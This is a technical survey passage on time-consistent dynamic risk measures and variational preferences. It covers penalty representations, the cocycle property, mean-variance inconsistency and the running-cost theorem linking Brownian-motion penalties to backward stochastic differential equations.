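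*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) gives up dynamic consistency instead. The agent updates every measure, foresees what she will do later, and chooses the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Robert Strotz proposed this approach, called consistent planning, in the 1950s for people whose tastes change. An agent who owns D knows that she will take the 45 after either toss, so the option to exchange D lowers its value to her from 48 to 45.

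| Agent | D at date 0, no exchange possible | D after the first toss | What she does when offered 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular set | 40 | 40 | takes it |
| Plan-dependent updating | 48 | 45 | keeps D |
| Consistent planning | 48 | 40 | takes it, as she foresaw |

The consistent planner would pay up to 3 today to remove the option. She would pay the same amount not to see the first toss before deciding, since without that news she would keep D. Critics find it paradoxical to refuse free information. Siniscalchi replies that by refusing it she also limits her future options, which is worth something to an agent who expects to depart from her plan. He infers this expectation from her preferences at date 0. If she is indifferent between having the option and being forced to take the 45, but would rather be forced to keep D, she must expect to take the 45.

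Plan-dependent updating is impractical for a supervisor who sees only a bank's position, because the capital requirement would depend on the alternatives the bank had rejected. Consistent planning keeps a coherent utility at each date, and it suits an investor who can commit herself or choose what to observe. Of the three, only the rectangular set gives a value that one can compute backwards through the tree, so it is the natural choice if the probabilities may really change between dates.

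### Payoffs that rise and fall together

Even with a rectangular set, time consistency conflicts with comonotone additivity, a property that many insurers and risk managers want. Two payoffs are comonotone if both are non-decreasing functions of the same random quantity. Neither can hedge the other, so it seems reasonable that holding both should bring no diversification benefit. A utility is comonotone additive if U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y) for all such pairs. Expected shortfall has this property.

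Delbaen (2019), in *Commonotonicity and Time Consistency for Lebesgue Continuous Monetary Utility Functions*, proves that a time-consistent utility can have it only if the first step is a plain expectation. His theorem has two periods and makes these assumptions:

- U_0 is coherent and relevant.
- U_0 belongs to a time-consistent family.
- U_0 is comonotone additive.
- U_0 is Lebesgue continuous, meaning that if uniformly bounded payoffs converge in probability, their values converge.
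- The date-2 information is atomless conditionally on date 1. Equivalently, date 2 reveals a uniformly distributed number that is independent of everything known at date 1.

Then there is a probability measure Q, equivalent to P, such that U_0(f) = E_Q[f] for every bounded payoff f known at date 1.

The proof takes any two payoffs f and g known at date 1, whether or not they are comonotone, and finds two comonotone payoffs ξ and η, due at date 2, with

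U_1(ξ) = f, U_1(η) = g and U_1(ξ + η) = f + g.

Time consistency and comonotone additivity then give

U_0(f + g) = U_0(ξ + η) = U_0(ξ) + U_0(η) = U_0(f) + U_0(g).

So U_0 is additive on date-1 payoffs, and continuity makes it an expectation.

As an example of how to find ξ and η, let f pay 1 after heads and g pay 1 after tails, with nothing otherwise. These two bets always move in opposite directions, so they are as far from comonotone as possible. After heads, let ξ pay 1 and η pay 0. After tails, let B be an event decided at date 2 whose indicator 1_B is worth 2/3 at that node. If B happens, ξ pays 1 and η pays 2. Otherwise, ξ pays −2 and η pays −1. The three possible pairs (ξ, η) are (−2, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). Neither payoff falls from one pair to the next, so ξ and η are comonotone. After tails, ξ is worth −2 + 3·(2/3) = 0 and η is worth −1 + 3·(2/3) = 1, as required, and their sum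 is worth 1.

In general, Delbaen places the pairs (ξ, η) on an L-shaped curve in the plane, along which neither coordinate decreases. The atomless assumption and Lebesgue continuity guarantee that a suitable event B exists, but there may be none on the two-coin tree.

Since f + g always pays 1, the values of the bets on heads and tails must add to 1. If the probability of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet is worth 0.4, and the sum is only 0.8. A worst-case agent with this range for the first toss therefore cannot be both time-consistent and comonotone additive once later information is rich enough.

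Lebesgue continuity cannot be dropped. The worst-case rule satisfies all the other assumptions but is not Lebesgue continuous. It assigns the value −1 to a possible loss of 1 whenever the loss has positive probability, however small, and 0 when the probability is zero.

The theorem allows caution in the second step. In Delbaen's counterexample to full linearity, date 1 reveals a number a, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bet that then pays 1 with probability q is worth q^(1+a), which is less than q, and the date-0 value is the mean of these date-1 values. With more dates, applying the theorem to the last date before the end shows that only the final step can involve caution. Continuous time has no final step, so the same assumptions make U_0 an ordinary expectation for all bounded payoffs, provided that the remaining information is atomless at every moment before the end, as with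 Brownian motion, and no new information arrives in a jump at the end.

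## Penalties on probabilities: the general variational utility

Under a worst-case rule, a probability measure either belongs to the agent's set or has no influence at all. If she believes that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, she takes 0.6 exactly as seriously as 0.5 and ignores 0.61. A penalty lets her take a measure less seriously the further it lies from what she believes. This is the role of c in the penalty formula from the first section:

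U(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + c(Q) }.

Any such formula defines a concave monetary utility. To prove the converse on a finite set of states, we have to find the penalty c from U alone.

### Finding the penalty

Let A be the acceptance set of U, and define

c(Q) = sup { E_Q[−X] : X in A }.

The penalty c(Q) is the largest expected loss, under Q, of any position that the agent accepts. If she accepts positions that lose heavily on average under Q, she does not take Q very seriously, so its penalty is high. For example, if Q differs from P, an agent who values payoffs at their mean under P accepts some payoff with mean zero under P and a negative mean under Q. She also accepts any multiple of it, so c(Q) is infinite. An agent who values payoffs at their worst case accepts only payoffs that never lose, so c(Q) is zero for every Q.

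To prove the formula, first take any payoff X and any measure Q. The payoff X − U(X) has value zero, so the agent accepts it. By definition, c(Q) is at least the expected loss of this payoff under Q, which is U(X) − E_Q[X]. Hence E_Q[X] + c(Q) ≥ U(X) for every Q.

It remains to find one Q that gives equality. Subtracting U(X) from X changes both sides of the formula by the same amount, so we can assume that U(X) = 0. Let B be the set of payoffs with strictly positive value. It is convex because U is concave, and open because U is continuous, and it does not contain X. By the separating hyperplane theorem there are weights w(ω), not all zero, such that

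Σ w(ω)X(ω) ≤ Σ w(ω)Y(ω) for every Y in B.

No weight can be negative. If w(ω) were negative, we could lower the right side without limit by raising Y in state ω, and Y would stay in B by monotonicity. We can therefore scale the weights to add up to 1, which makes them a probability measure Q with E_Q[X] ≤ E_Q[Y] for every Y in B.

Let Z be any acceptable payoff. By translation invariance, Z + ε has positive value for every ε > 0, so E_Q[X] ≤ E_Q[Z] + ε. Letting ε tend to zero gives E_Q[−Z] ≤ −E_Q[X] for every acceptable Z, so c(Q) ≤ −E_Q[X]. Hence E_Q[X] + c(Q) ≤ 0 = U(X), which together with the first inequality proves the formula. Setting X = 0 in the formula shows that the smallest penalty is zero.

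Other penalties may give the same utility, but none can be smaller than c. If c′ also represents U, then E_Q[X] + c′(Q) ≥ U(X) ≥ 0 for every acceptable X, so c′(Q) ≥ c(Q). For bets on a single toss, an agent who considers only the coins with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 assigns each bet the same utility as one who considers every p from 0.4 to 0.6, because the lowest mean always occurs at an end point. The smallest penalty is zero on the whole interval. The time-consistency results below concern this smallest penalty.

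### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the separating weights may fail to be a probability measure in the usual sense. Suppose the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with positive probability, and an agent values a payoff at the limit inferior of its payments as the state number grows. Her utility is monotone, translation-invariant and concave. Let B_n pay 1 in every state from n onwards and 0 before. She values every B_n at 1, although the payment in any given state drops to 0 as n grows. No penalty on ordinary probability measures can produce these values, because some measure Q would have a penalty below ½. The formula would then give B_n a value no greater than ½ plus the probability under Q of the states from n onwards, which is less than 1 once n is large.

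The Fatou property excludes such utilities. It requires that if uniformly bounded payoffs X_n converge to X with probability one, then

U(X) ≥ lim sup U(X_n).

For a concave monetary utility, this is equivalent to continuity from above, which means that the values of a decreasing sequence of payoffs fall to the value of its limit. Acciaio and Penner show that either condition holds exactly when the penalty formula holds with ordinary probability measures that assign probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P. They prove the result for later dates by applying the date-0 theorem to the mean of U_t(X), which is also a concave monetary utility.

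The infimum in the formula may not be attained. For example, the worst-case rule values a payoff uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at 0, but the payoff's mean is positive under every measure that the formula allows. Bion-Nadal (2006), in *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Processes, Cadlag Modification*, notes that some measure attains the infimum if U is also continuous along increasing sequences of payoffs. The worst-case rule lacks this continuity, for the same reason that it is not Lebesgue continuous.

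### Variational preferences

Economists derive the same formula from an agent's rankings instead of her prices. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence, mixing two options with the same sure amount never changes their ranking, whatever the amount or its share in the mixture. Maccheroni and colleagues weaken this axiom in their 2006 paper. Replacing one sure amount with another still cannot change the ranking if the share stays the same, but changing the share can.

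The entropic agent with γ = log 2 needs this freedom. She accepts X at a price of 1 but refuses two such contracts. One contract, X − 1, is an equal mixture of 2(X − 1) and a sure zero. She therefore ranks 2(X − 1) below zero, but ranks its mixture with zero above zero. Certainty independence forbids this, while the weaker axiom permits it because the share of the sure amount has changed. With the other standard conditions, the weaker axiom leads to

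V(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(X)] + c(Q) }.

Here a sure amount y with share 1 − α adds (1 − α)u(y) to the agent's utility in every state. Under the axiom, adding the same amount of utility in every state leaves rankings unchanged. This is translation invariance in units of utility, which is the same as translation invariance in money only if u is linear.

Suppose u(x) = √x, a payoff is 4 after heads and 16 after tails, and the penalty for assigning probability q to heads is 8(q − ½)². The utilities are 2 and 4, the adversary chooses q = 0.625, and V is 2.875, which is the utility of a certain payoff of about 8.27. Raising the payoffs to 9 and 25 adds one unit of utility in each case, and V rises by exactly 1. But adding 5 in cash to both original payoffs raises the certainty equivalent by about 5.52.

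The assumption is restrictive even in utility units, because it makes the agent's aversion to uncertainty independent of how well off she is. Xue (2012), in *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, axiomatises the preferences of agents who become more willing to bear uncertainty as they grow richer. Within that class, the variational preferences are exactly those with constant absolute uncertainty aversion.

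### Three forms of time consistency

For dates s before t, let A_s be the set of payoffs acceptable at date s, and let A_{s,t} contain those of them that are known at date t. Let c_s be the smallest penalty for U_s, and c_{s,t} the smallest penalty for U_s applied only to payoffs known at date t. The penalty c_{s,t}(Q) depends only on how Q distributes probability between dates s and t. For concave monetary utilities with the Fatou property, the following conditions are equivalent when each holds for all s before t:

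- Recursion: U_s(X) = U_s(U_t(X)) for every payoff X.
- Splitting: A_s = A_{s,t} + A_t.
- Cocycle property: c_s(Q) = c_{s,t}(Q) + E_Q[c_t(Q) | F_s] for every Q.

Splitting means that a position is acceptable today exactly when it is the sum of a payment due tomorrow that is acceptable today and a remainder that is sure to be acceptable tomorrow. Expected shortfall at α = 1/2 violates this in the running example. The payoff X − 1 has value 0 at date 0, so it is acceptable then. At date 1 it is worth −1 after heads and 1 after tails, so for the remainder to be acceptable, tomorrow's payment can be at most −1 after heads and at most 1 after tails. Even the largest such payment is worth −1 today under expected shortfall, so the agent refuses it.

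On a finite tree the proof is short. Take s = 0 and t = 1, and first assume the recursion. If X is acceptable today, write it as

X = U_1(X) + (X − U_1(X)).

The second part has value zero at date 1. The first part is known at date 1, and its value today is U_0(U_1(X)) = U_0(X) ≥ 0, so X splits as required. Conversely, let Y belong to A_{0,1} and Z to A_1. Then U_1(Y + Z) = Y + U_1(Z) ≥ Y, so U_0(Y + Z) = U_0(U_1(Y + Z)) ≥ U_0(Y) ≥ 0, and Y + Z is acceptable today.

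Next, assume splitting. Every payoff in A_0 is a sum Y + Z, and we can choose Y and Z separately, so the largest expected loss under Q is

c_0(Q) = sup over Y of E_Q[−Y] + sup over Z of E_Q[−Z].

The first term is c_{0,1}(Q). For the second term, we can choose Z separately at each date-1 node because locality lets the agent judge each node by itself. The largest expected loss at a node is c_1(Q), so the second term is E_Q[c_1(Q)]. The cocycle property follows.

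Finally, assume the cocycle property. By the penalty formula for payoffs known at date 1,

U_0(U_1(X)) = min over Q of { E_Q[U_1(X)] + c_{0,1}(Q) }.

At each node, U_1(X) is itself a minimum over conditional probabilities of the mean of X plus c_1. The first-step probabilities and the conditional probabilities at the nodes are separate choices that together make up one measure, so we can combine the minima:

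U_0(U_1(X)) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + c_{0,1}(Q) + E_Q[c_1(Q)] }.

The two penalties add up to c_0(Q) by the cocycle property, so the right side is U_0(X). When the penalties take only the values zero and infinity, this is the previous section's result on rectangular sets.

Several authors contributed to the theorem. Cheridito and colleagues proved that recursion and splitting are equivalent in the more general setting where the agent values whole processes. Kai Detlefsen and Giacomo Scandolo characterised time consistency by a condition with an infimum over penalties. Bion-Nadal introduced the cocycle property and first proved it equivalent to time consistency for utilities that are continuous along increasing sequences. Föllmer and Penner (2006), in *Convex risk measures and the dynamics of their penalty functions*, assumed only continuity from above and that some measure with the same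 impossible events as P has a finite penalty. Bion-Nadal removed the second assumption later that year. Delbaen, Peng and Rosazza Gianin (2008), in *Representation of the penalty term of dynamic concave utilities*, state all three forms for utilities, for both fixed and random dates.

Föllmer and Penner also found a fourth equivalent form, which describes how values move over time. Recursion and the penalty formula give U_s(X) ≤ E_Q[U_t(X) | F_s] + c_{s,t}(Q), and replacing c_{s,t}(Q) by means of the cocycle property turns this into

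U_s(X) − c_s(Q) ≤ E_Q[ U_t(X) − c_t(Q) | F_s ].

So the value minus the remaining penalty never falls on average under Q. The entropic penalty of the true measure P is zero at every date, so the entropic value itself never falls on average under P. With γ = log 2, the value of X is 1.607 at date 0, and its mean is 1.953 at date 1 and 4 at date 2. A firm that holds capital against X can therefore expect to release some of it as the coins land.

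Weaker consistency conditions correspond to weaker conditions on the penalty. Föllmer and Penner show that, under mild conditions, weak acceptance consistency holds exactly when E_Q[c_{t+1}(Q) | F_t] ≤ c_t(Q) for every Q. Ferrari, Laeven and colleagues (2026) prove in *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* that when interest rates are uncertain and cash no longer counts at face value, the penalty becomes an infimum over several ways of splitting a measure.

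### Discounting and the adversary's plan

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, extend the theory to an agent who consumes at every date and discounts later utility by a factor β per period. She values a consumption plan h at date t by

V_t(h) = min over Q of { E_Q[ u(h_t) + βu(h_{t+1}) + … + β^(T−t)u(h_T) | F_t ] + c_t(Q) }.

If her utility function is unbounded and she considers no state negligible, she is dynamically consistent exactly when she updates each measure by Bayes' rule and the penalties satisfy

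c_t(Q) = min over R of c_t(R) + βE_Q[c_{t+1}(Q) | F_t],

where R runs over the measures that agree with Q about the next step. They call this the no-gain condition. The minimum is the cost of distorting the next step alone. When β = 1, the condition is the cocycle property for consecutive dates.

The name comes from the game against the adversary, who can choose a measure Q in two ways. He can fix all of Q today and incur the penalty c_t(Q). Or he can fix only the next-step probabilities today, then fix the conditional probabilities at the next node once the agent reaches it, incurring a penalty each time. The right side of the condition is the expected discounted penalty for the second way.

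Valuing a plan in one step today assumes that the agent's imagined adversary chooses the whole distortion today, whereas valuing it in two steps assumes that he chooses again tomorrow. If the penalties for these two ways of choosing are always equal, he gains nothing by committing early or revising his plan, and the two valuations agree. Otherwise, he may plan one distortion today and choose another tomorrow, and the two valuations of some plan differ. The agent is therefore time-consistent exactly when the adversary is, which extends Epstein and Schneider's theorem on rectangular sets.

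Multiplier preferences satisfy the condition. The macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced them for agents who have a reference model P but worry that it is slightly wrong. The penalty is proportional to relative entropy:

c_t(Q) = θβ^(−t) · H_t(Q|P),

where H_t is the relative entropy of the probabilities still to come, given what the agent knows at date t. By the chain rule, H_t equals the relative entropy of the next step plus the Q-expected value of H_{t+1}. Since β·θβ^(−(t+1)) = θβ^(−t), discounting leaves the weights on the two parts equal, and the no-gain condition holds.

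The factor β^(−t) has the odd effect of making the agent less cautious simply because time has passed. At β = 0.95, the weight on relative entropy doubles in about 14 periods, which raises the penalty on distortions in units of current utility. Minimising over Q leaves an exponential certainty equivalent, so for a single payoff the multiplier agent makes the same choices as an agent who trusts P and has the more concave utility function −exp(−u/θ). We therefore cannot tell from those choices alone whether the multiplier agent doubts the model or simply dislikes risk.

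### Building penalties backwards

The cocycle property also provides a recipe for consistent utilities. At each node, choose a one-step penalty ψ_t(Q) that depends only on the probabilities Q assigns to the branches leaving that node and has a minimum of zero. Then add up the expected penalties that remain:

c_t(Q) = E_Q[ ψ_t(Q) + ψ_{t+1}(Q) + … + ψ_{T−1}(Q) | F_t ].

The one-step penalties can take different forms. Suppose the penalty for distorting the probabilities of the first toss is relative entropy divided by log 2, and the penalty for distorting those of the second is zero. Then X is worth 0 after heads, 2 after tails, and 0.678 at date 0.

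Cheridito and Kupper show that a single random penalty, the sum Ψ(Q) of all one-step penalties from date 0 onwards, gives the utilities at every date:

U_t(X) = min over Q of E_Q[ X + Ψ(Q) | F_t ].

This works because the adversary can choose the past steps so that they add nothing to the penalty. Conversely, every time-consistent concave monetary utility that is continuous from above has this form. A single penalty describes the utility at all dates, just as a single rectangular set does for a coherent family.

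Discounting multiplies the expected later penalties by β at each step. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that this backward construction yields every penalty that satisfies the no-gain condition. An agent can therefore put the same weight θ on relative entropy at every date by adding up discounted one-step entropies. Unlike the penalty in multiplier preferences, hers is then not proportional to the relative entropy of the whole future.

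### Mean minus variance

Investors often rank portfolios by their mean return minus a multiple of the variance, following Harry Markowitz and James Tobin. In an early version of their static paper, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004) list this rule among the variational preferences. The rule is translation invariant, because adding cash raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, but it is not time-consistent.

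Its penalty measures the distance between p and the reference probabilities q by squares instead of logarithms:

c(p) = θ( Σ p(ω)²/q(ω) − 1 ).

To find the utility, write p(ω) = q(ω)(1 + h(ω)), where the distortion h has mean zero under q. The penalty is then θE[h²]. If m is the mean of X under q, the adversary minimises

m + E[h(X − m)] + θE[h²].

Completing the square turns this into

m − Var(X)/(4θ) + θE[ (h + (X − m)/(2θ))² ].

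The last term is zero when h = −(X − m)/(2θ), which leaves the mean minus the variance divided by 4θ. This choice of h is possible only if no probability becomes negative, so X may exceed its mean by at most 2θ in any state. The 2005 paper has 2θ instead of 4θ in the denominator, which would be correct for a penalty half as large. The first section's coin penalty, 8(q − ½)², is the case θ = 2. The mean and variance there are both 4, so the formula gives 4 − 4/8 = 3.5, the same value found in that section.

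Mean minus variance/(4θ) is not monotone when X can exceed its mean by more than 2θ. With θ = 4, the formula is mean minus variance/16, which values a fair toss for 0 or 16 at 4. Raising the prize from 16 to 32 lowers that value to 0. The variational utility stays at 4, because the adversary makes the bad outcome certain at a penalty of 4 and cannot lower the value further. In the running example, X never exceeds its mean by more than 6, which is within the limit of 8.

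With θ = 4, X has mean 4 and variance 14, so its direct value at date 0 is 4 − 14/16 = 3.125. After heads it is worth 2 − 4/16 = 1.75, and after tails 6 − 16/16 = 5. These two values have mean 3.375 and variance 2.641, so the two-step value is 3.210.

The difference reverses the agent's preference between dates. Let W pay 1.71 if the first toss is heads and 4.96 if it is tails, regardless of the second toss. At date 1, X is worth 0.04 more than W in both cases, but at date 0, W is worth 3.170 and X only 3.125. An agent who owns X will therefore pay up to about 0.045 at date 0 to exchange it for W. At date 1 she will pay up to 0.04 to change back, whichever way the coin landed, so she can end up with X again and about 0.085 poorer.

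The direct rule deducts for the spread of the conditional means, 2 and 6, whereas the two-step rule deducts for the spread of the conditional values, 1.75 and 5. The conditional values are closer together than the means because the branch with the higher mean is also riskier. If the branch with the lower mean were riskier, the conditional values would be further apart than the means, and the two-step rule would give the lower value. The two rules give the same value if the conditional variance is the same at every node.

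With the squared distance, the penalty for distorting the second toss at a node G enters the date-0 penalty with weight p(G)²/q(G), but the cocycle property requires the weight p(G). Distortions are therefore penalized too heavily in branches that the adversary has made more likely and too lightly in those he has made less likely, so his plans for X change.

| Chance that the second toss is tails | Adversary's plan at date 0 | Adversary's choice at date 1 |
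|---|---|---|
| After heads | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| After tails | 0.833 | 0.750 |

At date 0 he plans to distort the second toss heavily after tails, because he has reduced the chance of tails to 0.375 and the penalty for distorting there is small. Once tails has come up, he faces the full penalty and distorts the toss less.

The rule even violates weak acceptance consistency. A contract that pays nothing after heads, and 5 or −3 with equal probability after tails, is worth zero at date 1 in either case, so the agent accepts it then. At date 0 its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 8.25, so it is worth −0.016 and the agent refuses it.

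An investor can restore consistency by applying the squared penalty to each toss separately. X is then worth 3.210 by definition. However, the value no longer depends only on the mean and variance of the final payoff. The rearranged payoff X′ has the same distribution as X but is worth 3.184.

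## Continuous time: the penalty as a running cost

On a tree, the penalty of a time-consistent variational utility is a sum of expected one-step penalties. If news arrives continuously, as in most models of financial prices, the sum becomes an integral over time. The penalty is then a running cost that accumulates for as long as the adversary distorts the probabilities. When all news comes from a Brownian motion, the penalty must have this form.

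### Distorting a Brownian motion

A random walk that moves up or down by √h on the toss of a fair coin, once every time step of length h, becomes a Brownian motion B as h tends to zero. The change in B over a period of length t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t, and changes over separate periods are independent.

Suppose the adversary raises the chance of an upward move from ½ to ½(1 + q√h). The mean of the step is then qh, so the walk drifts upwards at the rate q. He cannot change its volatility, because each step has size √h whatever its probability. In the limit he therefore chooses only a drift q_t at each moment, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The resulting measure Q has the density

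dQ/dP = exp( ∫ q_u dB_u − ½ ∫ q_u² du ),

with both integrals running from 0 to T. Under Q, B is a Brownian motion plus the accumulated drift ∫ q_u du. If B is the only source of news, every measure with the same impossible events as P has this form.

The relative entropy of one distorted toss is about ½q²h. Adding these up gives the formula that Kardaras and colleagues prove for a large class of measures,

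H(Q|P) = ½ E_Q[ ∫ q_u² du ].

### The running-cost theorem

In their 2008 paper, Delbaen and colleagues show that every time-consistent concave utility in this setting has a penalty of the same kind, with some convex function in place of ½q². They consider bounded payoffs, a fixed final date T and news from a Brownian motion in one or more dimensions. Valuation dates may be stopping times, and the assumptions are:

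- The utility is monetary and concave, and hence also satisfies locality.
- It is continuous from above.
- It is time-consistent for all stopping times.
- P has zero penalty at every date, so the agent accepts only payoffs with a non-negative mean under P.

For the last assumption, it is enough that some measure with the same impossible events as P has zero penalty at date 0, since that measure can then serve as the reference. Under these assumptions there is a function f(t, q), with values from zero to infinity, such that

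c_t(Q) = E_Q[ ∫ f(u, q_u) du | F_t ],

where the integral runs from t to T. The function is convex and lower semicontinuous in q, and it is zero at q = 0. It may also depend on the path of B up to date t. The utility is then

U_t(X) = inf over Q of E_Q[ X + ∫ f(u, q_u) du | F_t ].

Conversely, given the other assumptions, a utility whose penalty has this form is time-consistent.

### Why the penalty accumulates

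The reason is easiest to see for a constant drift q whose penalty depends only on how long the drift lasts. By the cocycle property, the penalty for a period of length s + t is the sum of the penalties for lengths s and t. The penalty must therefore be proportional to the length, with constant f(q).

In general, the cocycle property implies that the remaining penalty c_t(Q) never rises on average under Q, and it is zero at date T. If c_0(Q) is finite, the Doob–Meyer theorem then gives an increasing process A, starting at zero, with

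c_t(Q) = E_Q[ A_T − A_t | F_t ].

A_t is the penalty the adversary incurs by date t. Delbaen and colleagues show that if he switches from one measure to another at a stopping time and later switches back, A grows in each period exactly as it would under the measure he is using then. Its growth at any moment therefore depends on the past and on his current distortion, but not on his later plans. A does not grow while he uses the true probabilities.

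This argument works without Brownian motion. On the two-coin tree, A jumps at each toss by the penalty for that toss. When the information comes from a Brownian motion, A instead grows at a rate f(t, q_t), but the proof uses a continuous version of backward recursion.

### Backward recursion without steps

By translation invariance, a fair coin toss between m + z and m − z is worth m minus a deduction that depends only on z, half the gap between the two outcomes. The table splits the entropic values of X into m and this deduction, again with γ = log 2.

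| Toss | Mean of the next values | Half the gap | Deduction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.953 | 1.041 | 0.347 | 1.607 |
| Second, after heads | 2 | 2 | 1.087 | 0.913 |
| Second, after tails | 6 | 4 | 3.006 | 2.994 |

The date-0 value of X is its mean of 4 minus the expected deductions, 0.347 + ½(1.087 + 3.006) = 2.393.

In continuous time, the exposure Z_t replaces half the gap. It is the amount by which U_t moves when B moves by one unit. Over a short time h, a drift q changes the mean of the next value by Z_t·q·h and adds a penalty of f(q)h. The adversary can therefore lower the value at the rate g(−Z_t), where

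g(z) = sup over q of { zq − f(q) }

is the convex conjugate of f. The value today is lower than the mean of the next value by this deduction, so under P it must rise on average at the same rate:

dU_t = g(−Z_t) dt + Z_t dB_t, with U_T = X.

This is a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE) with driver g. The final value is given, and U and Z are the unknowns. A single equation can determine both because U_t may depend only on what the agent knows at date t. Similarly, the two values that follow a node on the tree determine both their mean and the gap between them.

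In 1990 Étienne Pardoux and Shige Peng proved that the equation has exactly one solution for every square-integrable payoff if g is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in z. Peng later introduced the term g-expectation for the starting value of such a solution, using the opposite signs. A driver may also depend on U, for example when interest rates are uncertain. Coquet, Hu and colleagues note in *Filtration-consistent nonlinear expectations and related g-expectations* (2002) that translation invariance holds exactly when the driver does not depend on U. Extra cash raises U but leaves Z unchanged, and translation invariance requires that it not affect the deduction.

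### Finding f

Coquet and colleagues also prove that a strictly monotone, translation-invariant and time-consistent valuation is a g-expectation if adding a payoff Y never raises the value by more than the highest mean Y can have when the drift stays between −μ and μ. The valuation then solves a BSDE with a Lipschitz driver that is at most μ|z|. They find the driver at z by determining how fast a position with constant exposure z must gain money to be worth zero. Every payoff then equals its value plus the result of holding a changing exposure that gains money at the corresponding rate at each moment.

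Entropic utility does not satisfy the condition for any μ, because its deduction grows with the square of the exposure. Ma and Yao point out that it therefore falls outside this theory. Delbaen and colleagues avoid this problem by first limiting the adversary to drifts of size at most n, while keeping the penalties unchanged. The limited utility is still time-consistent, because switching between two drifts within this bound gives another drift within it. For each payoff, some measure with the same impossible events as P now attains the minimum, which makes the utility strictly monotone. The theorem of Coquet and colleagues applies with μ = n and gives a driver g_n, which is convex because the utility is concave.

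Convex duality turns the driver back into a running cost,

f_n(t, q) = sup over z of { qz − g_n(t, z) },

which is infinite when q is larger than n. By a result of Pauline Barrieu and Nicole El Karoui, the penalty of the limited utility is the Q-expected integral of f_n.

Now let n grow. The functions f_n and f_{n+1} must agree for drifts of size at most n. If f_{n+1} were lower at some dates and in some states, we could choose a measure Q with drift only at those dates and in those states. Q would then have two different penalties, although both limited utilities use the original penalty c(Q). The functions f_n therefore define a single function f.

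When a measure Q has unbounded drift, Delbaen and colleagues use one more approximation, setting the drift to zero whenever it exceeds n. The removed drift no longer adds to A, and the remaining drift adds no more than before. As n grows, the penalties of the resulting measures converge to c(Q), so the formula also holds for Q.

The proof relies on information coming from a Brownian motion. Coquet and colleagues think their theorem is unlikely to extend in full to information that arrives in jumps, because a larger final payoff may then not give a larger solution of the BSDE.

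### A quadratic cost and a bound on the drift

If f(q) = q²/(2γ), the penalty is relative entropy divided by γ, so the utility is entropic, with driver g(z) = γz²/2. If instead f is zero for drifts between −κ and κ and infinite for all others, the utility is coherent, with driver g(z) = κ|z|.

The payoff σB_T with σ > 0 is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it, but its entropic and coherent values are easy to calculate. The exposure is σ throughout, so the deduction accumulates at a constant rate. The entropic value is −γσ²T/2 and the coherent value is −κσT. The table shows both for T = 1 and γ = κ = 0.5.

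| σ | Quadratic cost | Bound on the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

The two agents agree at σ = 2, but the entropic agent is more cautious than the other about larger positions and less cautious about smaller ones. Suppose that one unit of an asset pays B_T plus an average gain of 0.4 at T = 1, and that the agents can get any number of units for free. The entropic agent takes 0.8 units. The other agent takes none, because the adversary can remove up to 0.5 per unit. If the average gain is 0.6, the entropic agent takes 1.2 units, while the other agent wants as many as she can get.

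Only the second agent's value depends on when news arrives. The payoffs 2B_1 and B_4 have the same distribution, so both have entropic value −1. Under the drift bound, 2B_1 is worth −1 but B_4 is worth −2, because the adversary has four times as long to act on half the exposure.

Nested expected shortfall also reduces to a bound on the drift as the steps become short. For the earlier sum of 100 tosses, the nested value at α = 0.8 was −25. Splitting the same overall risk into n tosses and raising the level to α = 1/(1 + 2.5/√n), which is about 0.976 for 10,000 tosses, keeps the value at −25. In the limit, the nested utility becomes the coherent utility with κ = 2.5, applied to 10B_1.

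The bound can vary over time. In his work on m-stable sets, Delbaen proves that, with Brownian news, a closed convex set of measures containing P is m-stable exactly when one can describe it by giving a closed convex set of permitted drifts at each date and in each state. An m-stable set therefore corresponds to a running cost that is zero for permitted drifts and infinite for others. On the two-coin tree, the intervals for the chance of heads at each node correspond to these sets of permitted drifts.

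In an example from Kardaras and colleagues, f is the quadratic cost ½ηq², where the risk tolerance η may change with the date and the state. If η always lies between two positive constants, the value lies between the entropic values with those constant tolerances.

### Lower prices in incomplete markets

In an incomplete market, some risks cannot be hedged by trading. Suppose B and W are independent Brownian motions, and the agent can trade an asset whose price follows B but cannot trade anything linked to W. For simplicity, let the asset have no average gain and the interest rate be zero. A measure is risk-neutral if the asset also has no average gain under it. Under a risk-neutral measure, B must therefore have zero drift, but W may have any drift. The lower price of a payoff is its lowest mean over all risk-neutral measures.

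This lower price satisfies every assumption of the running-cost theorem. The running cost f is zero if B has no drift and infinite otherwise. The conjugate g is infinite for any nonzero exposure to W, because the adversary can give W any drift without penalty. The lower price is therefore not a g-expectation, as Delbaen and colleagues remark.

If the drift of W is unrestricted, a bet that pays 1 if W_T is positive has a lower price of zero at every date before T, because a strong enough downward drift makes its mean arbitrarily small. At T, its value jumps to 1 with probability ½. A solution of a BSDE driven by Brownian motion is continuous, so it cannot reproduce this jump. If the drift must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 and T = 1, the same bet is worth about 0.31 at date 0, and a BSDE with a finite driver describes its value.

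Under the theorem's assumptions, every dynamic monetary utility has a running cost, but only some of these utilities solve a BSDE. Kardaras and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they cite it as showing that any dynamic monetary utility is a g-expectation.

### Drivers that grow too fast

A finite driver g does not guarantee that the BSDE has a unique bounded solution. *Backward SDEs with superquadratic growth* (Delbaen, Hu and Bao, 2009) proves that, when f depends only on q and both f and g are finite, the BSDE has exactly one bounded solution for every bounded payoff if and only if g grows at most quadratically. This condition is equivalent to f growing at least quadratically, and also to U_0 being strictly monotone. Entropic utility is the borderline case because its driver is quadratic.

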